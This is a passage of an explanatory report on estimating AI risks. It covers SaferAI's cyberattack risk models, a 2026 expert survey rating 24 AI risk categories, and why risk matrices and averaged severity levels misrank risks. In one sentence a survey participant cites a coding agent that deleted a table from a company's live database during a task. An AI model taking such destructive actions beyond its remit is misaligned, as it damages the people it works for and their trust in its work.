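A reader named Fabien, commenting on SaferAI's post, doubted that multiplying the factors together works better than asking experts to estimate the total. He argued that if attacks become very profitable, more criminals will attempt them, and if losses grow, companies will spend more on defense. SaferAI's models miss both effects because they treat the factors as independent and hold defenses constant.

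Ignoring such links can distort the average. Suppose there is an even chance of five groups causing \$0.4 million per attack or 15 groups causing \$1.2 million per attack. Multiplying the average number of groups, ten, by the average damage, \$0.8 million, gives 8, but the two possible products are 2 and 18, which average 10. Better defenses would lower the total. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* notes that AI can help defenders considerably and that its net effect on cybercrime could even be beneficial.

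SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier and that, when asked for a total, each may imagine a different scenario. Its experts also agreed more readily on the parts than on the total. Fabien answered that if people agree on the parts but not on the total, they must disagree about how the parts fit together, and that using a model chosen by the organizers hides this disagreement.

In the worm study, by contrast, participants broadly agreed on the size of the risk but disagreed about which attackers would cause it and how capable they were. So agreement is a poor test of either method. The best test would be to compare the estimates with later losses, which SaferAI hasn't done yet. The group has said it would like to use both methods and check one against the other. For now, the models are more useful for finding out which steps stop attackers than for deciding whether a risk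 amounts to \$100 million or \$1 billion a year.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), from the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment, calls for bands of odds, which are coarser and less demanding than exact probabilities. Murray, Barrett and colleagues describe the method as multiplying the chance that a capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it if it exists, and the chance that the misuse causes harm. Wide bands suit the evidence better than exact probabilities do. Even so, the chance of a successful attack in SaferAI's small-company model ranged from 0.4 to 15 percent, which is too wide to fit in a band that covers a factor of ten.

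### Matching sources to entries

Incident records work best for harms that happen often and that someone has a reason to report, such as fraud. Risk models require a path to harm that analysts can divide into steps, so they suit cyberattacks and, with more guesswork, biological attacks. Forecasts can cover almost any question with a clear outcome and a deadline.

| Kind of entry | Most useful source | Main weakness |
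| --- | --- | --- |
| Frequent harm, such as fraud | Incident records | Unreported cases and unknown numbers of attempts |
| Rare attack with known steps, such as a worm | Risk model, checked against past attacks | Few past cases and links between factors |
| Political change with a clear outcome, such as democratic decline | Forecasts | Hard to separate AI's contribution |
| Gradual harm, such as job losses | Forecasts of economic statistics | Hard to separate AI's contribution |
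| AI escaping human control | Forecasts | No precedent and very large disagreement |
| Condition, such as competition between developers | None until someone writes a scenario | Each scenario covers only part of the entry |

Modeling the steps that lead to a harm is useful even when the likelihood estimates are poor, as with biological attacks. AI can supply knowledge, but some steps depend on physical work or hands-on skill. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* warns that these steps offer less protection as design software and automated laboratories improve. An analyst can watch for that change without knowing the overall probability of an attack.

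Risk models are much weaker for entirely new threats. Many estimates start from a baseline and multiply it by a factor for the help that AI provides, but if nobody has ever carried out an attack, the baseline is zero and so is the result. Murray and colleagues give the example of amateur hackers sabotaging a uranium plant, where an analyst would have to guess the number of future attackers without any past cases to work from.

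Gradual harms don't fit the models either. Murray, Barrett and colleagues don't claim that their method works for diffuse risks such as labor market disruption, where the damage spreads through many effects over time. Forecasters can predict the unemployment rate, but to isolate AI's effect they would also have to estimate what the rate would have been without AI.

SaferAI is developing a more qualitative approach for loss of control over AI, because analysts can't list the steps as confidently as they can for ransomware. Forecasts are the remaining option, but they settle little, as the tournament's eightfold disagreement about the likelihood of extinction from AI shows. Likelihood is even harder to estimate for the repository's entries on AI welfare, because researchers would first have to agree on what evidence would show that an AI system had suffered.

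## The 2025 expert survey that rated 24 AI risks

The largest attempt to rate AI risks is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026 by Alexander Saeri and colleagues at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland. They asked 272 experts how much harm each of the MIT repository's 24 subdomains would cause by 2030, including those with no incident record to count and no clear steps to model. For 18 of the 24 risks, the experts' average probability of a catastrophic outcome was at least 10 percent if nobody takes additional measures. The survey defined a catastrophic outcome as more than a million deaths, at least \$100 billion in losses or comparable damage to society.

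### How the experts gave their ratings

Participants needed two years of relevant work or three substantial publications on AI risk and governance. The team invited 826 people from its own list and from participants' recommendations, and 163 of them took part. About 109 others volunteered through a public form or joined through professional networks. The participants came from 37 countries, but 79 percent of those who gave a region were in North America or Europe. Among those who named an employer, 45 percent worked at universities, 5 percent in government and 4 percent (nine people) at frontier AI companies.

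Participants chose which of the 24 risks they knew enough about to rate. For each one, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, so 10 points on "catastrophic" meant a 10 percent chance of catastrophic harm. They did this once for a world without additional measures against AI risks ("business as usual") and once for a world with cost-effective ones ("pragmatic mitigations").

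The survey was a Delphi study with three rounds. In September 2025 the experts gave their first ratings and could add their reasons. In October and November they saw how the others had answered, read their anonymous comments, and could revise their own ratings. The team pre-filled each expert's earlier answers, which saved time but also made it easy to leave them unchanged. Of the 272 experts, 214 finished all three rounds.

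Some participants changed their minds. One raised their ratings for competitive dynamics after other people's comments persuaded them that severe harms can often be traced to companies cutting corners in a race. Others argued back. The team put AI-written summaries above the comments, and one participant objected to a view in the misalignment summary that AI systems have no goals of their own. As a counterexample, they cited a coding agent that deleted a table from a company's live database while carrying out a task.

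### The top five

The team ranked the risks by mean severity. As MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains, this means numbering the levels from 1 to 5, multiplying each number by its probability and adding up the results:

$$\bar{s} = \sum_{k=1}^{5} k \, p_k$$

A risk with a 20 percent chance of negligible harm, 30 percent each of minor and substantial harm, 15 percent of severe harm and 5 percent of catastrophic harm has a mean severity of 2.55. These were the five highest under business as usual:

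| Risk | Experts in the field | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Power centralization | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

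The order within this group means very little. The first three risks are tied to two decimal places, and the gap between first and fifth is 0.05. An expert could close that gap by moving five of the 100 points up one level.

The intervals come from bootstrapping, in which a computer repeatedly draws a new panel at random from the real one, allowing repeats, and records how much the average changes. All five intervals overlap, but the gap between 21.5 and 12.8 percent is probably still too large to be due to who happened to be in each panel. The half-point gap between dangerous capabilities and weapons could easily be due to that. The intervals don't show whether the experts as a group were too worried or not worried enough.

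False information would drop out of the top five if the risks were ranked by chance of catastrophe. Its chance is 12.8 percent, and at least three risks outside the table have a higher one. Governance failure is at 14 percent and misalignment at about 17 percent. Environmental harm is also at 17 percent, according to *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*, an article on the survey in the trade publication PPC Land. False information is in the top five only because mean severity also counts the middle levels.

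### What cost-effective measures would change

With pragmatic mitigations, mean severity fell for all 24 risks, by 0.36 to 0.53 points. Five risks still had more than a 10 percent chance of catastrophe: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralization. The chance stayed at 5 percent or above for all 24.

The team mostly describes these changes in percentage points, which makes the risks that started highest look the most responsive. The proportional falls show a different pattern. The table uses PPC Land's figures for environmental harm under business as usual and for false information with mitigations.

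| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Approximate fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% | 47% |
| False information | 12.8% | 7% | 45% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 43% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% | 39% |
| Environmental harm | 17% | 12% | 29% |

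Competitive dynamics responds the most to mitigation. One participant thought developers could reduce competitive pressure cheaply by forming a jointly owned insurance company that would set minimum standards and police its members. They were less sure that anything similar would work between countries. Environmental harm responds the least, and one expert who chose it as a top concern thought nobody was likely to tackle it in the current political situation.

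These drops are weak evidence of what any real policy would achieve. The team described the mitigations in a single sentence because they worried that details, such as a share of GDP, would anchor the experts on numbers they couldn't interpret. They acknowledge that the experts may therefore have imagined different policies. The same experts also answered both questions, and the second was clearly likely to prompt a lower number. One participant noticed that their estimates had shifted by about five points and wondered how much of that was a bias toward round numbers.

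### Who is exposed and who should act

The experts also rated how vulnerable seven kinds of actor are to each risk and how responsible those actors are for addressing it. They considered AI users and affected members of the public the most vulnerable, usually rating them 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. Companies that supply computing power and data were among the least vulnerable. The experts gave the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

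Agreement was strongest at the top of the scale. The team counted a rating as a consensus if at least 90 percent of answers were within one point of the median and more than 60 percent matched it exactly. Of the vulnerability ratings with a median of 5, 81 percent met this standard, compared with 14 percent of those with a median of 3. Part of that difference comes from the definition, because a median of 5 means about half the experts chose 5.

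According to the team, better evidence could settle disagreements about who is exposed to a risk, but not about who ought to deal with it. One participant compared AI to a knife and argued that a manufacturer held responsible for every stabbing would make only blunt knives. Another compared it to social media, where individuals share misinformation but the platforms are the best place to stop it.

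The ratings for 14 industries are more useful to a company than the overall ranking, because they vary with the kind of work it does. For example, the experts considered finance highly vulnerable to fraud. But these categories are broad too. One expert pointed out that "accommodation, food and other services", which got low ratings, includes charities, and cited a 2022 cyberattack on the International Committee of the Red Cross that exposed data on more than 515,000 vulnerable people.

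### Ratings against entry counts

The experts' ratings can be compared with how often each risk appears in the repository. In the 2025 revision by Slattery and colleagues, competitive dynamics accounted for about 1 percent of the 1,612 entries, or roughly 16. Lack of capability or robustness, meaning AI that fails under unfamiliar or difficult conditions, accounted for 9 percent, or about 145.

| Subdomain | Share of entries | In the survey's top five? |
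| --- | --- | --- |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 9% | No |
| Toxic content | 8% | No |
| Unfair discrimination | 6% | No |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 5% | Yes |
| Competitive dynamics | 1% | Yes |

Weighting risks by their number of entries would make lack of robustness count nine times as much as competitive dynamics. The experts rated competitive dynamics level with the highest-rated risk and gave lack of robustness a mean severity below 3.44. With pragmatic mitigations, lack of robustness also fell below the 10 percent line. If the experts are roughly right, this supports the flattening critique that the number of entries doesn't track expected harm.

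Some of the mismatch, though, arises because the two projects categorize harm differently. Each repository entry has only one subdomain, whereas the experts could count the same disaster under every category of risk that contributed to it.

### One disaster under several headings

This raises the rating for competitive dynamics more than it raises most others. Slattery calls competitive dynamics "an instrumental risk that creates other risks" in Burnham's MIT Sloan article, *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*. An expert who rates it has to imagine what a race between developers leads to, which can include almost any other risk on the list.

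Participants handled this in opposite ways. One gave governance failure a 40 percent chance of catastrophe because it directly causes other harms, such as the spread of autonomous weapons. Another gave lack of transparency only a low chance of harm because its effects belong under other headings. These two participants could expect the same future and still give very different ratings, and the survey's instructions don't settle which approach is right.

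The two risks with the highest chance of catastrophe also overlap. Under the team's definitions, the weapons and cyberattacks subdomain covers deliberate human misuse, while dangerous capabilities covers harm from what AI can do, whether through misuse, misalignment or accident. The team points out that an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon plausibly belongs in both. If its developer had skipped safety tests to beat a rival, and regulators had failed to notice, an attack with that weapon could raise the ratings of four subdomains.

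Competitive dynamics may still deserve a high rating. A measure that slows the race might prevent several kinds of disaster at once, which is a good reason to prioritize it. But a funder who treats the 24 ratings as separate amounts of harm will count some disasters several times.

### No single figure for AI as a whole

It is tempting to combine the 18 risks above 10 percent into one probability. If each had exactly a 10 percent chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

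$$1 - 0.9^{18} \approx 85\%$$

The risks are not independent. If every catastrophe the experts imagined came from dangerous capabilities and also counted under other headings, the chance of at least one would be only 21.5 percent. Higher estimates would also fit the survey's results. The team never asked the experts for the joint probability, and MIT Sloan's press release, *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), warns against combining the ratings.

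Public accounts of the survey haven't always kept to this. *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026), a news item from the University of Queensland, where several of the researchers work, cites one of them, Michael Noetel, as saying that the experts saw at least a 10 percent probability of catastrophic outcomes from AI. The ratings support that figure as a lower limit, but the statement sounds as if the experts had been asked for this probability, and they weren't. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* opens with a "very real risk" that AI could cause an international catastrophe within five years.

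Neil Thompson described the findings in the press release as "a call to arms" and said that nuclear power and aviation would treat such risks as intolerable. The paper makes a similar comparison, citing American guidelines for dam safety. A 10 percent chance over five years is about 2 percent a year, which would be alarming for a dam. But engineers can inspect a dam and study how others have failed, whereas the survey's percentages are averages of opinion. Slattery is more cautious in Burnham's article, saying the team isn't claiming that these things will definitely happen.

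### What the experts counted as a catastrophe

In the survey, experts judged that 18 risks could be catastrophic. A risk could reach that level through financial losses alone, without causing a million deaths. Some participants wrote that AI-related fraud and cyberattacks were each already causing catastrophic losses every year. If all the experts had agreed, the ratings for those risks would have been close to 100 percent.

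One participant made the sharpest criticism of this part of the survey, calling the question about inequality and unemployment "severely flawed". If a million software engineers who each earned \$100,000 were out of work for a year, they would lose \$100 billion. The survey's scale counts losses but not gains, so this would be classed as catastrophic, even though the participant thought it could happen in a future where most people are much better off.

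The team acknowledges that experts may have imagined different kinds of harm when rating the same level of severity. It didn't record which kind each expert had in mind, so nobody can separate the expected deaths from the expected bankruptcies. The 11 percent for inequality and unemployment with mitigations is close to the 12 percent for weapons and cyberattacks, but the first may mostly reflect lost income and the second mass killing.

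The missing baseline that Vasco Grilo noticed also affects this survey's ratings, because an expert who counts every loss involving AI will give a higher rating than one who counts only the additional losses AI causes.

### Different panels for different risks

The survey's ranking compares ratings from 24 overlapping panels of very different sizes, such as 163 experts for transparency and 34 for environmental harm. People who study a risk know more about it, but many chose the subject because it worried them. If environmental harm specialists are more worried about their field than privacy specialists are about theirs, environmental harm will rank higher for that reason alone.

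One question avoids this problem. All 272 experts saw all 24 risks and picked up to three that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8 percent, followed by power centralization with 23.5 percent, disinformation and influence with 22.1 percent, and loss of consensus reality and dangerous capabilities with 21.6 percent each. (PPC Land reported that fraud and scams came first with 27 percent, but that share belongs to weapons and cyberattacks.)

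Three of the top five risks by severity are also in the top five here, which is some reassurance that specialists' worries about their own subjects didn't produce the whole ranking. The other two, competitive dynamics and false information, are not. Opinion was also widely spread. If everyone had picked three risks at random, each risk would have been chosen by about 12.5 percent of respondents, and even the most popular choice got only about twice that.

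Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among the top concerns but 20th by severity. The team suggests that the experts may have been reacting to prominent risks outside their own fields, or weighing concerns that the severity scale doesn't capture. The second explanation seems plausible because one participant described overreliance as a gradual erosion of judgment that becomes very hard to reverse, and the scale doesn't measure that kind of harm.

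None of this corrects for who agreed to take part. Four out of five people the team invited directly didn't complete the survey, and the team acknowledges that those who volunteered may be more worried about AI than their colleagues. It defends using specialists by arguing that comparing 24 technical risks takes knowledge that general forecasters lack. That is a good reason to trust the experts' explanations of how a harm could happen, but knowing how an attack works doesn't make someone good at judging whether its probability is 1 percent or 10 percent.

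The survey's authorship also complicates outside review. The paper has 188 authors, many of whom took part in the survey, which means that many of the people best placed to criticize it aren't independent of it. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the work and reviewed the design, and two of its employees are among the authors. The team says the bank didn't influence how the data were collected, analyzed or reported.

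### Why every risk looks fairly likely

The survey's ratings are surprisingly close together, given that the list includes both weapons of mass destruction and toxic chatbot replies. Even under business as usual, every risk had a rated chance of catastrophe above 5 percent and none was above 21.5 percent, so the highest rating is at most about four times the lowest. These ratings therefore only partly fix a catalog's tendency to make unequal risks look equal.

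The way the experts gave their answers may have contributed to this. Fox and Clemen found that when people divide probability among categories, their estimates lean toward an equal split. An equal split of 100 points among five severity levels puts 20 on "catastrophic". Suppose the experts gave that starting point a quarter of the weight and their own considered judgment the rest. They would rate a catastrophe that they really thought had a 0.1 percent chance at

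$$0.25 \times 20\% + 0.75 \times 0.1\% \approx 5.1\%$$

If experts thought a catastrophe had a 20 percent chance, they would still rate it at 20 percent. A two-hundredfold difference between the probabilities they believed would shrink to a fourfold difference between their ratings, which is about the spread the survey found.

The calculation doesn't prove that this happened, and some participants clearly didn't split their estimates equally. One gave negligible and minor harm from disinformation only 0.1 percent each, and another was more than 99.999 percent sure that the risk to AI welfare would not materialize. The team could test for the effect by giving half of a new panel a six-level scale, which would lower the equal share to about 17 percent, and checking whether that half gives catastrophe a lower probability.

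Averaging could push the figures up further. Suppose eight of ten experts give a catastrophe a 1 percent chance and the other two give it 46 percent. The mean is 10 percent, ten times what most of the panel estimated. The survey reports means, and its experts disagreed most about how many points to give the catastrophic level. The participant who gave governance failure 40 percent was on a panel that averaged 14 percent. A minority of very worried experts could determine whether a risk near the 10 percent line counts among the 18.

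### The panel's figures and the forecasters'

The survey team cites forecasting tournaments that put the probability of a catastrophe from AI by 2030 at between 0.01 and 0.35 percent. Its own panel gave dangerous capabilities alone 21.5 percent, which is at least 60 times as high.

Different definitions of catastrophe could explain much of the gap. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament required about 800 million deaths, and financial losses alone didn't count. If disasters that kill a million people are 30 times as likely as disasters that kill 800 million, a forecast of 0.35 percent on the tournament's definition becomes about 10 percent on the survey's, before counting any financial losses. A forecast of 0.01 percent becomes only 0.3 percent, so definitions can't easily explain the gap between the panel and the least worried forecasters.

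The tournament took place in 2022, three years before the survey. The survey is also becoming outdated, since its last round closed five months before Anthropic previewed Mythos.

The team says its results are broadly consistent with forecasting platforms, to within an order of magnitude, and cites a question on the forecasting site Metaculus. This is weak support, because any forecast between 1 and 100 percent is within an order of magnitude of 10 percent. The Metaculus question also uses different thresholds: 1,000 deaths (a thousandth of the survey's) or \$200 billion in losses (twice the survey's).

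The panel and the forecasters can't both be well calibrated unless the definitions explain nearly all of the gap. Until some outcomes are known, a reader who needs a probability would do better to use both sets of figures as a range than to pick one.

### Ratings for 24 headings, not 1,725 entries

The experts rated each subdomain from its name and a short definition, so the catalog's individual entries still have no ratings. Each subdomain rating covers an average of about 72 entries.

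A heading's rating is at most an upper limit for each entry below it, since no single weapon can be more likely to cause a catastrophe than the whole category of weapons and cyberattacks. An upper limit above 5 percent is useless for an entry about chatbots that break social norms by sharing information, because the limit comes from a heading that also covers violent extremism.

Broad categories have an advantage in the ranking for the same reason. A category that includes malware, nerve gas and autonomous weapons gives experts more ways to imagine a disaster than a narrow one. If the repository had put the three in separate subdomains, each would probably have received a lower rating, and one or more might have missed the top five. The team recognizes that its groupings may hide important differences and suggests studying the variation within the highest-priority risks next.

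## Combining likelihood and severity into a ranking

After experts have rated the likelihood and severity of every risk, someone still has to combine the two ratings into one ranking. Many organizations do this with a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood levels on one axis and severity levels on the other. Each cell has a color, usually green for low priority, yellow for medium and red for high, and each risk takes the color of its cell.

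Risk matrices are popular largely because anyone can read them. Organizations use them for terrorism, highway construction and climate change. A search of one industry database returned 527 papers mentioning them, according to JPT, a magazine for petroleum engineers. When Cox examined the mathematics of matrices in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), little research had tested whether they improve decisions. He found that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10 percent of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

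### Worse than a coin toss

The smallest matrix has two levels each for likelihood and severity. Suppose both run from 0 to 1, with the line between "low" and "high" at 0.5. A risk is low priority if both values are below 0.5, high priority if both are above it, and medium priority if only one is.

The matrix then rates a data leak with a likelihood of 0.49 and a severity of 0.49 as low priority, and an insulting chatbot reply with a likelihood of 0.51 and a severity of 0.01 as medium priority. But the leak's expected harm is about 47 times the reply's (0.49 × 0.49, or about 0.24, compared with 0.51 × 0.01, or about 0.005).

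How often this happens depends on how likelihood and severity are related. In many fields they are negatively correlated, meaning that the worse a harm is, the less often it happens. People work hardest to prevent the worst harms, which is one reason for this. Cox studied a simple version in which likelihood equals a constant minus severity. If the constant is 0.75, the two-by-two matrix gives these results:

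| Severity | Likelihood | Expected harm | Priority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.065 | Medium |
| 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.135 | Low |
| 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.140 | Low |
| 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.090 | Medium |

Every low-priority risk on this line has an expected harm above 0.125, and every medium-priority risk has an expected harm below 0.125. The matrix is therefore wrong whenever it ranks one of these risks above another, while a coin toss would be right half the time. Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" in such cases.

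Negative correlation doesn't always have this effect. If the constant is 1.2 instead of 0.75, the risks with the most expected harm fall in the high-priority cell and the matrix orders the cells correctly. It also orders them correctly if likelihood and severity rise together. Users therefore need a rough idea of where their risks lie to know whether to trust a matrix, but people often use a matrix because they lack that information.

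### What a consistent matrix looks like

Cox also worked out what a matrix would need in order to avoid the worst errors. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post, explains his three conditions:

1. Weak consistency: every risk in a red cell has more expected harm than every risk in a green cell.
2. Betweenness: a small rise in likelihood and severity can't move a risk straight from green to red. It has to pass through another color.
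3. Consistent coloring: risks with equal expected harm have the same color. No grid can manage this everywhere, so Cox requires it only for red and green and lets the colors in between break the rule.

A red cell therefore can't share an edge with a green one. Risks with equal expected harm lie on a downward-sloping curve, because as severity rises, likelihood must fall to keep their product the same. If such a curve crosses the shared edge, part of the green cell lies above it and part of the red cell lies below it, which makes some green risks worse than some red ones. So a consistent matrix needs at least three colors, and a two-by-two grid can't satisfy betweenness.

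For a three-by-three grid with equal steps and three colors, only one coloring meets all three conditions:

| | Low severity | Medium severity | High severity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High likelihood | Green | Yellow | Red |
| Medium likelihood | Green | Yellow | Yellow |
| Low likelihood | Green | Green | Green |

This grid would be a poor guide to AI catastrophes. Any harm with a likelihood below one-third is green, even if it is the worst on the scale. The highest probability of catastrophe in the MIT expert survey was 21.5 percent, so all 24 catastrophes would be green. A green risk can also still have a much higher expected harm than a yellow one. A 30 percent chance of the worst outcome has an expected harm of 0.30 and is green, while a risk with likelihood and severity both at 0.34 has an expected harm of 0.12 and is yellow.

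Logarithmic scales, on which each level might be ten times the one below, avoid much of this trouble. They give small probabilities their own levels, and they turn curves of equal expected harm into straight diagonals that a designer can follow when coloring the cells. But if each level covers a factor of ten, expected harm can still vary a hundredfold within a single cell.

In *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) tested a logarithmic matrix on twelve infections that can spread through donated blood in Canada. The more severe infections were much rarer, with a correlation of −0.81, so Cox's problem could have arisen. The matrix still separated the low risks from the medium ones correctly. It misranked risks only after the researchers added four invented data points, two of which were rated medium despite having less expected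 harm than a real infection rated low.

The test was fairly easy, since none of the real infections fell in the high or very high categories. Even so, the low category contained risks that differed by a factor of a thousand. Vatanpour and colleagues conclude that people should keep using matrices, but only to inform decisions, not to drive them.

Whatever scale it uses, a risk matrix can rank risks in the wrong order if raters score the severity of each event separately and the top frequency level has no upper limit. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, repeats an example of Cox's that uses a US military standard. One machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks ten pounds once a week. Both leaks arguably count as "frequent", but a one-ounce leak is "negligible", so the first machine gets a medium rating and the second a high one.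 Yet the first leaks 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second. AI-enabled fraud could be rated too low in the same way if each theft is small.

### Arithmetic with levels

Many organizations also number the levels and then add or multiply the numbers. As Krisper points out, the numbers show only the order of the levels, so twice the score doesn't mean twice the risk. Wolters Kluwer, which sells business software, criticizes an example from Britain's Civil Aviation Authority in which the scores imply that a "remote" and "hazardous" event is twice as risky as an "improbable" and "major" one.

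*The Trouble With Risk Matrices* (Wall, 2011) describes a US Army matrix that weights likelihood at 0.4 and severity at 0.6. Wall writes that the Army multiplies the weighted scores, but the figures in the grid come from adding them. An "unlikely" catastrophe and an "almost certain" event of "marginal" severity both score 3.2. Wall found no explanation of the weights, so a commander can't tell why these two should be equal.

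The mean severity that the MIT team used to rank its 24 risks is also arithmetic with levels. Suppose a billing error is certain to cause harm at level 3, and a financial crash has an even chance of causing harm at level 1 or level 5. Both have a mean severity of 3. If level 3 means a loss of \$10 million, level 5 means \$100 billion and level 1 means nothing, the expected losses are:

$$\text{billing error: } 1 \times \$10 \text{ million} = \$10 \text{ million}$$

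$$\text{crash: } 0.5 \times \$0 + 0.5 \times \$100 \text{ billion} = \$50 \text{ billion}$$

The crash has 5,000 times the expected loss of the billing error, yet the two would tie in the ranking.

They tie because each level on the scale spans several powers of ten, while the average treats every step between levels as equal. A typical loss at level $k$ of the survey's money scale is roughly

$$L_k = 10^{2k+1} \text{ dollars}$$

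which is \$1,000 at level 1, \$10 million at level 3 and \$100 billion at level 5. Averaging the levels averages the exponents. The result corresponds to the geometric mean of the losses, which is much less sensitive to very large losses than the ordinary average. For the crash, the geometric mean of \$1,000 and \$100 billion is \$10 million, exactly the cost of the billing error. An insurer that used this figure to price a policy against the crash would soon be bankrupt.

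Averaging levels gives a rise in losses from \$1,000 to \$100,000 the same weight as a rise from \$1 billion to \$100 billion, but hardly anyone who has to pay for the losses would consider the two equally bad.

### How averaging affects the survey's top five

Dangerous capabilities and false information have nearly the same mean severity, at 3.49 and 3.44, but the experts gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5 percent chance of catastrophe and false information a 12.8 percent chance.

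The means are close because the experts expected false information to do slightly more harm when it isn't catastrophic. Without the catastrophic level, the average is about 3.2 for false information and 3.1 for dangerous capabilities. On a five-point scale, this small difference offsets most of the gap in the chance of catastrophe.

If a catastrophe costs \$100 billion in both cases, dangerous capabilities have a higher expected loss in dollars than false information. Catastrophes alone account for an expected loss of at least \$21.5 billion for dangerous capabilities and \$12.8 billion for false information. Given its mean severity, false information can have at most about a 64 percent chance of "severe" harm, which would add \$6.4 billion if every severe outcome cost the maximum of \$10 billion. Its total would then be about \$19 billion.

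False information could still be the worse risk, because the catastrophic level has no upper limit. It would rank higher than dangerous capabilities if its catastrophes cost twice as much on average. The survey can't settle this because it included no question about how large a catastrophe would be. Many of the catastrophes the experts had in mind may also have involved deaths or the loss of democracy rather than financial losses.

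The MIT AI Risk Initiative ranks risks by their average level but describes its top five as those with the "most severe expected harms". Readers who know the term "expected harm" from risk analysis will probably take this to mean probability times harm.

MIT's *Severity × Likelihood Scatterplot* can also hide rare catastrophes. It places each risk by its mean severity and its chance of causing substantial harm or worse, with more serious risks toward the upper right. A risk with a 95 percent chance of negligible harm and a 5 percent chance of catastrophe would have a mean severity of only 1.2 and sit near the lower left. If the catastrophe cost \$100 billion, the expected loss would be \$5 billion. That is 500 times the expected loss from the billing error, yet the billing error would sit much farther up and to the right. The panel's average ratings are much less extreme than this example,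 so the chart probably misplaces few of the current 24 risks. It would be more misleading for single catalog entries, some of which describe harms that would either be catastrophic or not occur at all.

### Showing the whole distribution

The simplest way to avoid these problems is to publish all five probabilities for each risk. MIT FutureTech does this in a heatmap, where darker cells mark the levels to which experts gave more of their 100 points. Readers can see at once whether experts put most of a risk's points in the middle or at the two ends.

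The heatmap has 120 numbers, five severity levels for each of 24 risks, and people dividing a budget will still want something shorter. It also averages across experts, which can hide disagreement. If a risk has half its points on "negligible" and half on "catastrophic", every expert may be unsure, or half the panel may be certain of disaster while the other half is certain that nothing will happen. More research might help in both cases, but in the second it would be useful to ask the two groups what they disagree about.

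### Exceedance curves

An exceedance curve gives the chance that losses will pass each amount:

$$S(x) = P(L > x)$$

Here $L$ is the total loss over a stated period and $x$ is any amount the reader cares about. Krisper recommends comparing this curve with a second one for "risk appetite", which sets the highest acceptable chance of passing each amount. In this invented example, a regulator compares two risks over one year:

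| Loss | Fraud | Attack on the power grid | Highest acceptable chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More than \$100 million | 90% | 6% | 50% |
| More than \$10 billion | 2% | 4% | 5% |
| More than \$100 billion | 0.01% | 2% | 0.5% |

Fraud is more likely to cost over \$100 million, and the grid attack is more likely to cost over \$10 billion, so neither is simply the larger risk. Both exceed the regulator's limits, but at different loss amounts. The regulator needs to make ordinary fraud less common and to stop a grid attack from becoming a national disaster. A single ranking of the two risks would lose this information.

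*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) calls for models that estimate the probability of passing a specific harm threshold within a set period. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, which describes SaferAI's cyberattack models, notes that decision-makers may prefer this probability to an expected level of harm.

SaferAI's published ranges show how uncertain the estimators are about average yearly harm, not how much actual losses vary from year to year. Suppose an analyst is sure that an attack has a 1 percent chance each year of costing \$10 billion and otherwise costs nothing. The average loss is then \$100 million a year, with no uncertainty, but the loss in any given year is either zero or \$10 billion. SaferAI's 95th percentile of \$1.7 billion for ransomware against small companies is therefore a high estimate of the average yearly loss, and it doesn't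 mean that losses have a 5 percent chance of passing \$1.7 billion next year.

The MIT survey's ratings come closer to an exceedance curve, which shows the chance of harm at or above each level of severity. If a risk has a 5 percent chance of catastrophic harm, 15 percent of severe harm and 30 percent of substantial harm, then it has a 20 percent chance of at least severe harm and a 50 percent chance of at least substantial harm. The resulting curve is rough and has no single unit, because harm could reach each level through deaths, lost money, privacy violations or any of the other kinds of harm.

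Organizations that want to keep a risk matrix can base it on probabilistic forecasts. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) proposes a way to do this for public hazard warnings. It derives the warning level from probabilistic forecasts of severity or impact, so that forecasters can later check how well their warnings performed.

### Weights that users choose

Most ways of ranking the survey's risks are versions of one formula:

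$$V = \sum_{k=1}^{5} w_k \, p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability of harm at level $k$ and $w_k$ is the weight given to that level. Weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 give mean severity. Weights of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1 give the chance of catastrophe, and weights in dollars give expected loss. A published ranking always uses some set of weights, even if nobody mentions them.

The ranking depends on the choice of weights as well as the experts' answers, even within the survey's top five. Competitive dynamics ranks just above power centralization by mean severity (3.49 versus 3.47) but below it by chance of catastrophe (16.6 versus 18.0 percent), though both gaps are too small to matter much.

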